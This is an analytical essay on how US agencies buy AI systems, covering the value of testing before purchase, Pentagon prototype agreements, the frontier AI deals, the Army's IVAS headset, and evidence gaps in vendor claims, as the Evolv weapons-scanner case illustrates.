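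Fear of missing out is harder to document because nobody writes it in a contract file, and it looks much like a reasonable concern about rivals. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the buyer would lose by waiting three months, and whether anyone has tried to estimate it. The January strategy gives officials a reason to adopt AI whether or not waiting would do harm. The Department of War gave each service and command 30 days to name at least three AI projects to speed up, and military exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a funding review.

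Hegseth also ordered that future funding should depend mainly on how much people use AI systems and on their "mission impact". Mission impact could capture reliability if somebody defines it well. Usage is easier to count, but it doesn't measure how often the systems' answers are right. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, already lists a million GenAI.mil users and nearly 40 million prompts among its achievements for 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reported that adoption was still under 50%.

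### What a test is worth

A simple calculation can show when speed is worth the risk. Suppose a system costs 100, is worth 180 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and has a 0.6 probability of working. Buying it now gives an average net gain of 0.6 × 180 − 100 = 8.

Now suppose the agency can first run a perfect test, which costs 5 and takes six months. If the system would be useful for five years when bought now, the delay removes a tenth of its value, leaving 162. The agency buys only if the system passes, so testing first is worth 0.6 × (162 − 100) − 5 = 32.2, about four times as much as buying now.

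The advantage comes from not paying for a system that fails. Buying now wastes 100 with probability 0.4, an average loss of 40. The test avoids that loss at a cost of 5, plus an average of 10.8 in value lost to the delay. If p is the probability that the system works, buying at once is better than testing when

18p + 5 > 100(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 0.81. An agency that is already that confident should skip the test, provided its confidence has some basis. If officials put the probability at 0.9 because the vendor's demonstration impressed them, they will buy at once. If the true figure is 0.6, that decision costs them 24 on average.

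The answer also depends on how much value the delay destroys.

| Value lost through delay | Value of a working system after the delay | Testing first, if p = 0.6 | Buying at once is best if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 43.0 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 162 | 32.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 144 | 21.4 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 126 | 10.6 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 108 | −0.2 | 0.56 |

With p at 0.6, buying at once is better only when delay would destroy more than about a third of the system's value. That takes a delay of about 19 months for a system with a five-year life whose benefits arrive evenly, but less than four months for a model that the agency expects to replace after a year. Hegseth's argument is therefore much stronger for AI models than for most things governments buy. But a two-week test of the same model would lose only about 4% of its value and would fit within his 30-day target, so a short test is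 usually the sensible response to a short-lived product. Buying without a test makes most sense in an emergency, such as when an army is under attack by a new type of drone and even two weeks may be too long to wait.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test passes 90% of the systems that work and 20% of those that don't. The agency then buys a working system with probability 0.54 and a useless one with probability 0.08, so testing first is worth 0.54 × 62 − 0.08 × 100 − 5, or about 20. That is well below the 32 from a perfect test but still better than the 8 from buying without testing. Testing stops being worthwhile once the test passes more than about half of the systems that don't work, because the agency then learns too little to justify the expense and delay.

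In the example so far, a failed system is useless but does no harm. If it also does harm worth 50 before anyone switches it off, for instance by wrongly refusing benefits, buying now is worth −12. Using the perfect test first is still worth 32.2, because the agency never uses the bad system.

Easy cancellation has the opposite effect. If the agency could cancel a failed purchase after paying 40 instead of 100, buying at once would be worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 40 = 32, about the same as testing first. This is a good argument for trials and short contracts, but it assumes that the agency notices the failure quickly and is willing to cancel.

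### Promises that depend on performance

A government can commit to buying a product before there is evidence that it works, and pay only if it does. Under an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that does not yet exist or is not yet available, provided it meets a stated standard.

The best-known case is a pilot in which donors committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccine for low-income countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues belonged to the expert group that helped design the pilot, so they were not disinterested reviewers. The designers chose a disease for which vaccines were already in late development, partly to get results quickly. The pilot is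 therefore better evidence that a conditional promise can widen access to a nearly finished product than that it can persuade companies to begin research.

Making payment conditional on the system working does not remove the risk. If the agency in the example pays 100 only for a system that works, the deal is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to it, but the vendor may not accept that price. A vendor that has to spend 100 whether or not it succeeds, and also puts its chances at 0.6, needs about 167 to break even. At that price the deal is worth 8 to the agency, the same as before. Conditional payment helps when the vendor knows more than the buyer, because a vendor that knows its system does not work has little reason to accept. It also helps when the vendor can improve its chances by taking more care.

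A conditional promise needs a standard that an outsider can check. For the benefits tool, the agency could promise to pay if the tool makes no more than one error in 473 of the agency's recent claims, as counted by someone independent. Such a condition is much harder to write for a general assistant meant to make office staff more productive. Vaccine buyers could also rely on established clinical trials and regulators, but most AI buyers have no equivalent.

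Companies often use a looser version of the same idea. The leading product developers that GAO studied review the case for each product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated a basic working design. US defence budgeting makes this difficult, because the Pentagon has to secure funding years ahead, before it fully understands whether a programme's technology, cost and schedule are realistic.

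## How does a prototype agreement turn into a large purchase?

A prototype agreement lets the Pentagon pay for a working model before deciding on a larger order, roughly as those companies do. How well this protects the buyer depends on who judges whether the prototype worked and what evidence they use.

### From prototype to production

The Department of Defense makes prototype agreements under 10 U.S.C. 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. These agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal contracts. Congress first allowed such agreements in 1989, for research by a single defence agency. It later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

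The legal definition of a "prototype" includes a proof of concept, a business process and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A chatbot that a company already sells can therefore count as a prototype if the Pentagon tries it on a new military task.

The usual route has five steps:

1. Officials invite proposals and choose one or more vendors, using competition as far as is practicable.
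2. They negotiate the work, the payments and the other terms with each vendor.
3. The vendor builds the prototype and tries it out.
4. The Pentagon determines that the vendor has successfully completed the project.
5. The Pentagon may then award follow-on production to the same vendor without a new competition, through another "other transaction" agreement or an ordinary contract.

The Pentagon can legally award follow-on production without a new competition only if it selected the prototype vendor competitively. That selection happens when officials have mostly proposals to compare, and the winner may face no rival once there is a product to judge. Since December 2022, the Pentagon has been able to make these awards even if the original request for proposals did not mention follow-on production. A company that ignores a small prototype project may therefore miss its only chance to compete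 for a very large order.

Any company can take part if the agreement meets one of four conditions: a "nontraditional" defence contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part; all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors; at least a third of the money comes from outside the federal government; or a senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement. GAO lists companies as large as Microsoft as nontraditional. A traditional company such as Lockheed Martin can lead a project that has a nontraditional subcontractor. About 94% of the money from 2021 to 2024 went to agreements reported to have significant nontraditional participation, but the Pentagon does not know how much of that money reached nontraditional companies.

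Larger agreements need approval from more senior officials.

| Expected cost, with all options | Who must approve | When Congress must hear |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting office, or the director of certain agencies | No notice required |
| Prototype, over $500 million | Senior procurement executive, or the director of certain agencies | At least 30 days before |
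| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A senior official, such as a military service's acquisition chief | When the official uses the authority |

These officials must confirm in writing that the agreement meets the legal conditions and that using this type of agreement is essential to the project's success or to national security. They do not have to confirm that an independent party has tested the system or that it meets a stated error rate.

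### What the government gives up, and what it gains

Under an other transaction agreement, the government has to negotiate for many protections that are standard in ordinary contracts. The government can normally end an ordinary contract at any time, while the vendor generally cannot, but some of these agreements let either side withdraw. Many ordinary contracts also require the vendor to follow federal cost-accounting standards and provide data that justify its prices. One official who had managed a production agreement told GAO that an ordinary contract would have given the government a better deal.

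Officials can write any of these protections into a prototype agreement, but they have to think of them and negotiate for them. This takes experience, and one part of the department has turned down requests for production agreements because it had too few people with enough experience.

Procurement ethics requirements still apply, and GAO can usually inspect a vendor's records if the agreement provides for payments of more than $5 million. That right does not cover a company that has had no other agreement in the past year giving the government audit rights, which could include an AI company new to government contracting.

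In return, the Pentagon can attract companies that would otherwise refuse to deal with it, and it can often move faster. Space Force officials told GAO that a streamlined selection process cut two to three months from an expected five. But the awards GAO examined took from one to 16 months, and the department, in its own guide, calls it a myth that these agreements are always quicker.

### Who decides that a prototype has succeeded?

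The U.S. Code does not define "successfully completed", so the department that wants the system decides what counts. The agreement can set the criteria, and a careful programme office could include something like the condition suggested earlier for the benefits tool, of no more than one error in 473 recent claims, counted by someone independent. Another office could require only a demonstration, and the law would let it order production on that basis.

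The vendor helps write the terms of a prototype agreement. Officials told GAO that they liked sharing draft wording with vendors and refining it together, which the rules for ordinary competitive contracts restrict. This can prevent requirements that no product could meet, but it can also let a vendor steer the definition of success toward what its product already does well. GAO reported no case of such steering, but its review focused on spending records and the move to production, so it might not have found one.

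Criteria also show little if the two sides agree on them after seeing the results, for the same reason that an agency should not extend a test from 299 claims to 473 after seeing an error. And a prototype can meet its criteria without being reliable. If the project's purpose is to show that software can plan a supply route, one good plan may be enough to complete it. A production order that follows still commits the agency before the software has been shown to be reliable.

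Prototype agreements are still a good way to find out that something doesn't work. The Army used one to develop a longer-range howitzer, found that the new gun tube and turret could not withstand repeated firing, and cancelled the project in 2023. These agreements also let several vendors build rival versions at the same time. The Space Force did this in 2023 with four teams working on command software for missile-warning satellites.

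Many officials are also cautious about moving to production. GAO looked at 18 weapons projects that began with prototype agreements. In ten of them, officials had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts for more development and testing before production. In only two did officials plan to use the authority to skip a new competition. In another two, they planned to rely on prototype agreements alone, and in the remaining four they had not decided how to proceed.

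That is less reassuring about AI than about missiles, because officials said the direct route to production works best for small, software-heavy projects. The production agreements GAO found were mostly for software, IT systems or adapted commercial products. In March 2025 Hegseth made other transaction agreements the default for projects on the Pentagon's software route, and an executive order the next month directed the department to prefer them more widely.

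One of the larger software cases is a system for running background checks on federal employees. The Pentagon signed a prototype agreement in 2018 and planned to have the system fully in use in 2019. Despite several delays, the Pentagon still awarded a production agreement in 2021, and it had obligated $324 million by April 2025. GAO had earlier found that the programme lacked a reliable schedule or cost estimate.

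The proposed FoRGED Act would let the Pentagon skip the prototype stage and award production agreements directly for "emergent or proven technology". Contracting officials told GAO that this could attract more companies but would need careful vetting, since the technology would not have been tested in a prototype phase. Congress had not made this change by September 2026, according to *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, PolicyRisk's online copy of the law.

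### How often prototypes lead to large orders

Nobody knows how often prototype agreements lead to large purchases, because the Pentagon doesn't systematically track which ones lead to ordinary contracts. In fiscal year 2024, it obligated over $16 billion on prototype agreements and $2 billion on production agreements. Over four years, prototype agreements accounted for 90% of the $62.9 billion obligated on both. The small share for production agreements doesn't mean that few prototypes lead to purchases, since many may lead to ordinary contracts instead.

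For fiscal year 2023, the department counted by hand 48 ordinary production contracts that had followed prototype agreements. GAO found that only seven of them were ordinary production contracts, and most of the others were prototype or production agreements. Officials said they had mistakenly left a field out of the form, and they added it the following year. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to track these contracts properly.

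Another problem with comparing the two totals is that a "prototype" agreement can itself be the large purchase. The Space Development Agency buys satellites with five-year lives and replaces them with improved versions, each batch under a new prototype agreement. Through its two projects in GAO's sample, the agency planned to put more than 100 satellites into service by 2026 without any production agreement.

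Outsiders have even less information. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that other transaction agreements do not have to appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site.

### The frontier AI agreements

The best-known AI purchases of this type are the four agreements that the Pentagon's AI office signed in the summer of 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an award with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). The companies would receive the full amounts only if the office exercised all its options (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Pentagon initially obligated only about 1% of OpenAI's ceiling.

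The gap between the money obligated on contracts and their potential value has grown across federal AI buying. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* reports that between its 2022 and 2024 reviews, the money obligated on AI contracts rose from $261 million to $675 million, while their potential value rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion. The obligated share fell from about 74% to 15%. Some of the difference may never be spent, but it gives vendors a reason to expect more spending.

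An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the work was meant to prepare for a possible production order (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*). What the company's tools would be used for was "yet to be determined". The two sides had thus planned a route to a large order before they knew what the system would be for, and nobody can write a meaningful test of a system without knowing its purpose.

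In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made the related objection that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than these agreements allowed. The objection would be weak if the agreements had only paid for trials, since a trial can end before all the testing is done, but it is stronger if the Pentagon put the systems to work without waiting.

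The prototypes seem to have moved into use quickly. The journalist Sam Biddle and a legal group sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that the prototypes became the basis of AI tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Almost any useful software could meet that description, though the redacted pages may contain a stricter requirement.

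In February 2026 the Pentagon and OpenAI expanded their agreement, which now runs until June 2027. The terms are disputed. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the government released a version asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the version was final, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A model with a low refusal rate can still give wrong answers, because the rate measures only how often the model declines requests.

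Later that month OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. The contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* cites a 2023 directive that requires rigorous verification of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. That testing requirement does not obviously apply to a model that summarises intelligence reports.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with a wider group of companies. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven that day. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) listed eight in a July letter to Hegseth: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them because of its dispute with the department over terms of use.

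Three of the four companies went from prototypes to classified networks in under a year. The Pentagon did not publish the terms of the May deals, so it is unclear whether they are follow-on production awards, additions to the prototype agreements or something else. Warren complained that Congress had received almost no details either, and that the Pentagon's only evidence of success so far was the number of people using AI and how much they used it. In the letter, Warren asked what tests the department runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. The department may have seen a private version, and its agreement may not oblige it to pay anything, but no evidence of the model's reliability was available to outsiders.

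### The Army's headset

The AI agreements are too recent to show how such purchases turn out, but the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) has been through every stage of the process. IVAS is a headset that displays maps, targets and other information in front of a soldier's eyes. Microsoft adapted it from a commercial product. Its main problems were with comfort, night vision and reliability, so it shows more about the contract route than about AI.

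The Army signed a prototype agreement with Microsoft in 2018 and a separate production agreement, worth up to $21.88 billion over ten years, in 2021. Press accounts often merge the two. For example, Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them* dates the $22 billion award to November 2018. The distinction matters because the Army had more than two years of prototype work to learn from before it signed the larger agreement.

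GAO reported in 2020 that the original 24-month schedule was aggressive and that the headset depended on 15 critical technologies. The Army's research command considered these technologies mature, but the Pentagon's research and engineering office rated the risk as high.

The Army ran repeated field trials of the headset, asked soldiers what they thought and changed the design in response. Its stated aim was to tie the programme's success directly to whether soldiers accepted the headset. But the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that officials had never decided how much acceptance was enough. The auditors reviewed 56 survey questions from a two-week trial in April 2021 and found both favourable and unfavourable answers. Without a minimum level of acceptance, these answers could not settle whether the headset was ready. Officials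 at Army Futures Command, which plans the Army's modernisation, sensibly took acceptance to mean a soldier "doing their job better and quicker using IVAS", but nobody had attached a number to that definition.

By then the production agreement was in place and the Army planned to buy 121,500 headsets, although the first full operational test would not take place until mid-2022. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use.

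The Army called that figure misleading because it was a ten-year ceiling that included all possible sales to other services and foreign militaries. The DoD Inspector General answered that the Army might still spend all of it. In the end, the programme cost about $1.8 billion, or 8% of the ceiling.

The Army also objected that acceptance is hard to measure objectively. It said that tiredness, bad weather and attachment to old equipment affect what soldiers say, and that soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the trucks that replaced horses. It also argued that the surveys were meant to guide design choices, not to decide whether to start production. The auditors agreed that new equipment can be unpopular at first, but they still wanted each programme to have a stated goal, which officials could tailor to the programme.

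The auditors have the stronger argument. If the Army distrusted opinion surveys, it could have set a minimum for performance instead, such as requiring that soldiers hit at least as many targets as they do with their current equipment. The 2022 operational test made that comparison. Soldiers wearing the first version hit fewer targets, and engaged them more slowly, than with their existing equipment, Task & Purpose reports. Some felt disoriented or suffered headaches, eye strain, neck strain or motion sickness.

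Congress had been more careful with the money than the Army. In March 2022 it withheld $350 million of that year's IVAS purchasing funds until the Army completed the operational test and briefed the responsible committees. Withholding funds in this way can make a commitment conditional after a contract is signed.

The Army still ended up with nearly 10,000 version 1.0 and 1.1 headsets, which are now going into storage. GAO reported in June 2026 that the Army might use some for testing, and that three attempts over eight years had produced nothing soldiers could use in combat. In another assessment, quoted in Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026), GAO called the headsets obsolete and said an Army evaluation had found them no better than existing equipment.

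In reply, Army officials told Task & Purpose that they had decided not to issue the headsets because of soldiers' feedback and because their operational reliability was "not acceptable". They made that decision after the Army had finished buying them. The Army also received more than 400 prototypes of version 1.2, which it said fixed enough of the reliability and night-vision problems but cost too much to produce in quantity. It has used some of them at the Mexican border.

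It is hard to say how much of the $1.8 billion the Army could have saved by testing first. Some of the money paid for development, which the Army would have needed anyway. But it could have tested a few hundred headsets before buying thousands.

The contract route let the Army move to a very large production agreement without first saying what result would be good enough, but it was not the only cause, and perhaps not the main one. Carmen Malone, who oversees audits of weapons purchases for the Pentagon's inspector general, told a House hearing that fast-moving requirements led the programme to adopt immature technologies. Many weapons bought under ordinary contracts have failed for similar reasons, and GAO has listed weapons buying as high-risk since 1990, long before prototype agreements became common.

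IVAS also provides little evidence about whether early commitment makes vendors hide faults. Soldiers complained directly to Army testers, and neither the auditors nor GAO accused Microsoft of concealing anything. The Army kept buying even though it knew about many of the problems.

The Army is now trying again with a new prototype programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command. In September 2025, Anduril announced that the Army had chosen it to develop a prototype. The company has also been showing its own headset, EagleEye, which puts the battery in the soldier's chest plate to take weight off the neck.

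## What can an agency find out before it signs?

An agency is in its strongest position just before it signs, because the vendor wants the sale and the agency can still walk away. It can watch a demonstration, send a questionnaire, ask for certificates and references, run a pilot, try several products side by side, or test them on its own data. The later options in this list generally provide stronger evidence but require more work from the agency.

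Officials at four agencies and the Department of Commerce told GAO that they had trouble working out how to test AI systems both before and after an award. Staff at NIST, which is part of Commerce, said that well-defined, universal tests do not exist yet because AI services vary so much. At Veterans Affairs, the team buying a tool to help assess benefit claims said it lacked the technical expertise to write good criteria for choosing a vendor. GAO's review covered 13 AI purchases and drew on interviews with the officials in charge and on 44 contracts and agreements that the four agencies had awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. It gives no error rate for any of the 13 systems, so it is better evidence of how agencies buy AI than of how well the AI works.

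### Demonstrations and sales claims

A demonstration lets officials see what a product does and whether their staff could work with it. It is weak evidence of reliability because the vendor usually chooses the examples. Officials can learn more from it by bringing their own cases, including some their staff found hard.

Agencies can also find out the price. Army officials told GAO about proposals to license AI targeting software for the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The fees would have added more than $500 million a year to the cost of the vehicles, and the Army rejected the proposals.

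Sales claims can be much stronger than the evidence behind them. Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from keys and laptops. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a case against Evolv over its advertising. The FTC alleged that the company had promised schools that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, more than 800 schools had the scanners, generally under contracts lasting several years. In October 2022 a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

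Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from misrepresenting what its scanners can do or how they performed in tests, and required it to let certain schools cancel contracts from 2022 and 2023. In a statement quoted in NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, the company said the FTC had objected to old marketing materials, not to the "core efficacy" of the product. That is a fair point, since the case was about advertising, but it is of little help to a school that had only the advertising to judge the scanners by.

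### Vendor questionnaires

A questionnaire at least lets the agency choose the questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments founded in 2023, publishes one called the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as intended use, training data and performance. More than 300 public bodies use it, and the coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable registry.

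*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines vendors' answers on 39 completed FactSheets and draws on interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers separately scored the answers from 1 to 3 on a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. In typical answers, vendors said they had gathered their data "with proprietary methods" or had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what the images showed. Another ten gave the type of data but rarely its origin.

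Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, though eighteen of them mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. Some of the other forms gave numbers that a buyer could hardly use, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If that vendor had tested 20 questions, the true error rate could be as high as 28%. With 1,000 questions, it could be as high as about 12%. No vendor reported a result on a public test set, so an agency could not compare two products on the same test. However, a vendor can train its system on the questions in a public set, which would make the results less reliable.

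The vendors had reasons for saying so little. Several feared that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain what they wrote, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Many build their products on another company's model and do not know what data went into it. The registry also serves as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, and some buyers are happy with a sales pitch. A finance specialist in one city government told the researchers that how the product solved the problem mattered to them, but the programming did not.

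These reasons better explain why vendors don't disclose their training data and methods than why they don't disclose their results. A vendor can state its error rate, how many cases it tested and how it chose them without revealing how the product works. If a vendor omits its error rate, the agency has to ask whether the vendor never measured it, got a poor result, or worries that a rival will advertise a better one.

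Kuehnert and colleagues, who do not accuse vendors of bad faith, recommend treating the answers on the form as the start of a conversation. For example, if a vendor writes that it handles bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask what the reviewers check. One privacy specialist in a city government said that a vendor had made an honest attempt at the form because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions were not a trap. The coalition's own reviewers mainly check that forms are complete, and the researchers advise it not to base its quality certification on the forms alone. They want agencies to add audits, pilots and tests.

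All the interviewees came through the coalition, and none of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees, so large companies such as Microsoft may behave differently. Scoring the forms also took judgement. But vendors that join a group devoted to AI governance are probably more open than most, and over half of them still reported no results.

### Certificates and outside test reports

Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often fall back on certificates. A common one is SOC 2, an auditor's report on how well a company protects its customers' data. It helps an agency judge whether a vendor will leak benefit claims, but not whether the vendor's tool will sort them correctly. Agencies have no comparable certificate for accuracy or bias.

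SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026) reported that two Evolv products are now designated anti-terrorism technologies under a federal law that limits sellers' liability after an attack. Officials look at evidence of effectiveness before they grant this status, but a school cannot learn a product's detection rate from it.

A report from an outside laboratory should be much better evidence if the laboratory is independent. In 2021 Evolv let the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), at the University of Southern Mississippi, test its scanner at a stadium in Ohio. According to the public report, the scanner scored 2.84 out of 3 and caught many types of gun every time.

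There was also a longer, private report, which the security research firm IPVM obtained through a public-records request and shared with the BBC. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, the report scored the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, which it missed in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, or about ten times. That test is too small to establish the miss rate precisely, but one miss is enough to refute a claim to detect all weapons, and even on a generous reading of the numbers, the scanner would miss more than one large knife in five. NBC Chicago reported that the scanner also missed very small handguns on two attempts.

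Emails and drafts showed that an Evolv employee had used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and the conclusion that the scanner did not consistently detect knives. NCS4 told the BBC that it had used tracked changes to collect feedback and had not let Evolv edit the report directly. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* alleges that Evolv paid for the testing, devised the criteria and went through at least 14 drafts. According to NBC Chicago, the FTC later alleged that Evolv had helped draft the report and removed negative findings.

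Evolv said in its defence that it told customers about the scanner's limits in private, and that publishing them would give attackers a blueprint. A public list of the knives the scanner misses would indeed help attackers. That is a reason to show buyers the full report in confidence, as the testers had recommended, but it does not excuse publishing only the favourable half as an independent verdict.

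Evolv had the bad results removed while it was looking for customers. This complicates the claim that early commitment makes vendors hide faults, because the wish to win a sale can be reason enough to hide them before any buyer has committed.

An agency that receives an outside report should ask who paid for it and who chose the test cases, and should get the full report from the laboratory. It should also check that the test took place. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reported that Evolv had changed its statements about testing by the British government to "better reflect the process taken".

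### References from other buyers

An agency can learn things from other customers that a vendor may not mention. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the Granite School District in Utah called its Evolv scanners an "effective deterrent" and said that students had brought in fewer weapons since the scanners arrived. The district may be right, but scanners that miss weapons also produce low counts, so the reference is only as reliable as the district's other ways of counting weapons.

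That reference is more useful on cost. The district pays $280,000 to lease the scanners for four years and $250,000 a year for staff to run them, so over the four years the staff cost more than three times as much as the machines. A school weighing a promise of big labour savings would want to know that.

Vendors offer their happiest customers as references. A careful buyer also looks for former customers, such as the school district in Utica, New York, which cancelled its Evolv contract after a 2022 stabbing.

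Federal agencies should be able to get this sort of information from one another, but GAO found that they rarely write it down. Veterans Affairs kept no record of what it learned from SoKat, the suicide-risk tool it retired before production, even though it had several other AI purchases with the same aim. FEMA also kept no record of what it learned from its damage model. None of the four agencies' policies required staff to record such lessons, and officials at all four told GAO that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO recommended that each agency require its staff to collect lessons and add them to a shared repository run by GSA, and all four agreed.

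Such a repository would cost far less than a round of testing, and vendors could not choose what went into it. Each entry would need to record the model's version.

### Pilots

In a pilot, the agency tries the system in its own setting with its own staff. Pilots are good at exposing faults that users can see. In November 2026 a Pennsylvania high school switched off Wi-AI, a weapons detector from another company, because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns (TechSpot, *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector*, 2026). The school was one of several that had agreed to help train the system.

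Faults that nobody sees are harder to find before signing. New York City tried Evolv's scanners in its subway in the summer of 2024. Mayor Eric Adams said every turnstile would eventually be able to spot a gun, CBS News reported. Police carried out 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days. The scanners gave 118 false alarms, and police found 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The Legal Aid Society, which had opposed the pilot, called it "objectively a failure".

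The false alarms are the most informative of these counts. They came to 4.3% of scans, and at that rate 100,000 passengers would set off about 4,300 of them. If the 12 knives were the only real finds, about one alarm in eleven was genuine. The share of useful alarms may be lower still, because the police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket knives that passengers are allowed to carry.

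The absence of gun detections is much harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody carried a gun through a scanner, or somebody did and the scanner missed it. Police reported no searches of people the scanners had let through, so their figures cannot separate the two. To measure misses, they would have had to send officers through with test weapons, as the NCS4 testers did at the stadium. People with guns could also have refused the scan or used another entrance, and the police did not say how many riders refused.

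The same problem affects any AI system that looks for something rare. If the benefits agency pilots its sorting tool and caseworkers check only the claims the tool sends them, they will find every false alarm but miss every ineligible claim that went straight to payment. They also need to check a random sample of the paid claims.

A pilot's results also depend on the system's settings. Evolv scanners had a false alarm rate of 4.3% in the subway and 50% at the school. These rates are consistent, because the school had turned up the sensitivity to miss fewer knives. A vendor can reduce either false alarms or misses by letting the other increase, so the agency has to measure both at the same setting. It also has to say beforehand what results it will accept, which the Army failed to do with its headset.

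Officials may also be reluctant to publish a disappointing result. New York's police released their figures two months after the pilot ended, in a four-sentence statement that followed repeated requests from City & State (2024), a local politics magazine. The statement left out how long each scan took and how many officers the scanners needed. Still, the city had not yet signed a contract, so it could decide not to buy the scanners. Baltimore's school system took a bigger risk that year. It signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv while the FTC was still investigating the company, Government Technology reported.

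The scanners may still suit some buyers. A stadium operator who worries mostly about guns and long queues might accept that some knives will get through. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reported that Evolv gained 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026. Whether those customers chose well depends on which weapons they need to stop, and at what rate.

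### Side-by-side trials

An agency that tries only one product has nothing to compare it with. Maven avoided this problem by giving several vendors small trial contracts, and its managers now write performance requirements into the terms before they award follow-on contracts. GSA offers similar comparisons to the whole government through USAi. FedScoop reported that agencies can use it to compare chatbots "head-to-head" and see GSA's scores before they buy. GSA told GAO that it also runs reliability tests before it awards multiyear contracts. GSA's chief AI officer told FedScoop that the agency wanted to see how well models matched what the companies had advertised.

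Because all the products are tested on the same tasks under the same conditions, a difference in their scores is much better evidence than a difference in their brochures. The winner may still not be good enough, and its score will usually overstate its accuracy. Suppose five vendors offer tools that each sort 95% of claims correctly, and the agency tries each tool on 100 claims. The chance that at least one gets 98 or more right is nearly one half. An agency that chose that tool expecting 2% errors would get 5%. It can avoid this mistake by testing the winner again on new claims.

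General tests also have limited value for particular jobs. A chatbot that does well on a standard set of questions may do badly on one state's benefit rules. In March 2026 GSA and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced that they would work together on clearer ways to test AI before agencies use it. That should improve testing methods, but each agency will still have to supply its own test cases.

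### Government tests that outsiders cannot read

Smaller buyers could use the government's tests of commercial models if the results were published, but the case of Grok suggests that they often can't. In 2025 GSA's AI safety team tested Grok before the agency agreed to offer it across the government. An official told FedScoop that the team had looked for biases and the causes of safety problems, and that GSA then decided agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines.

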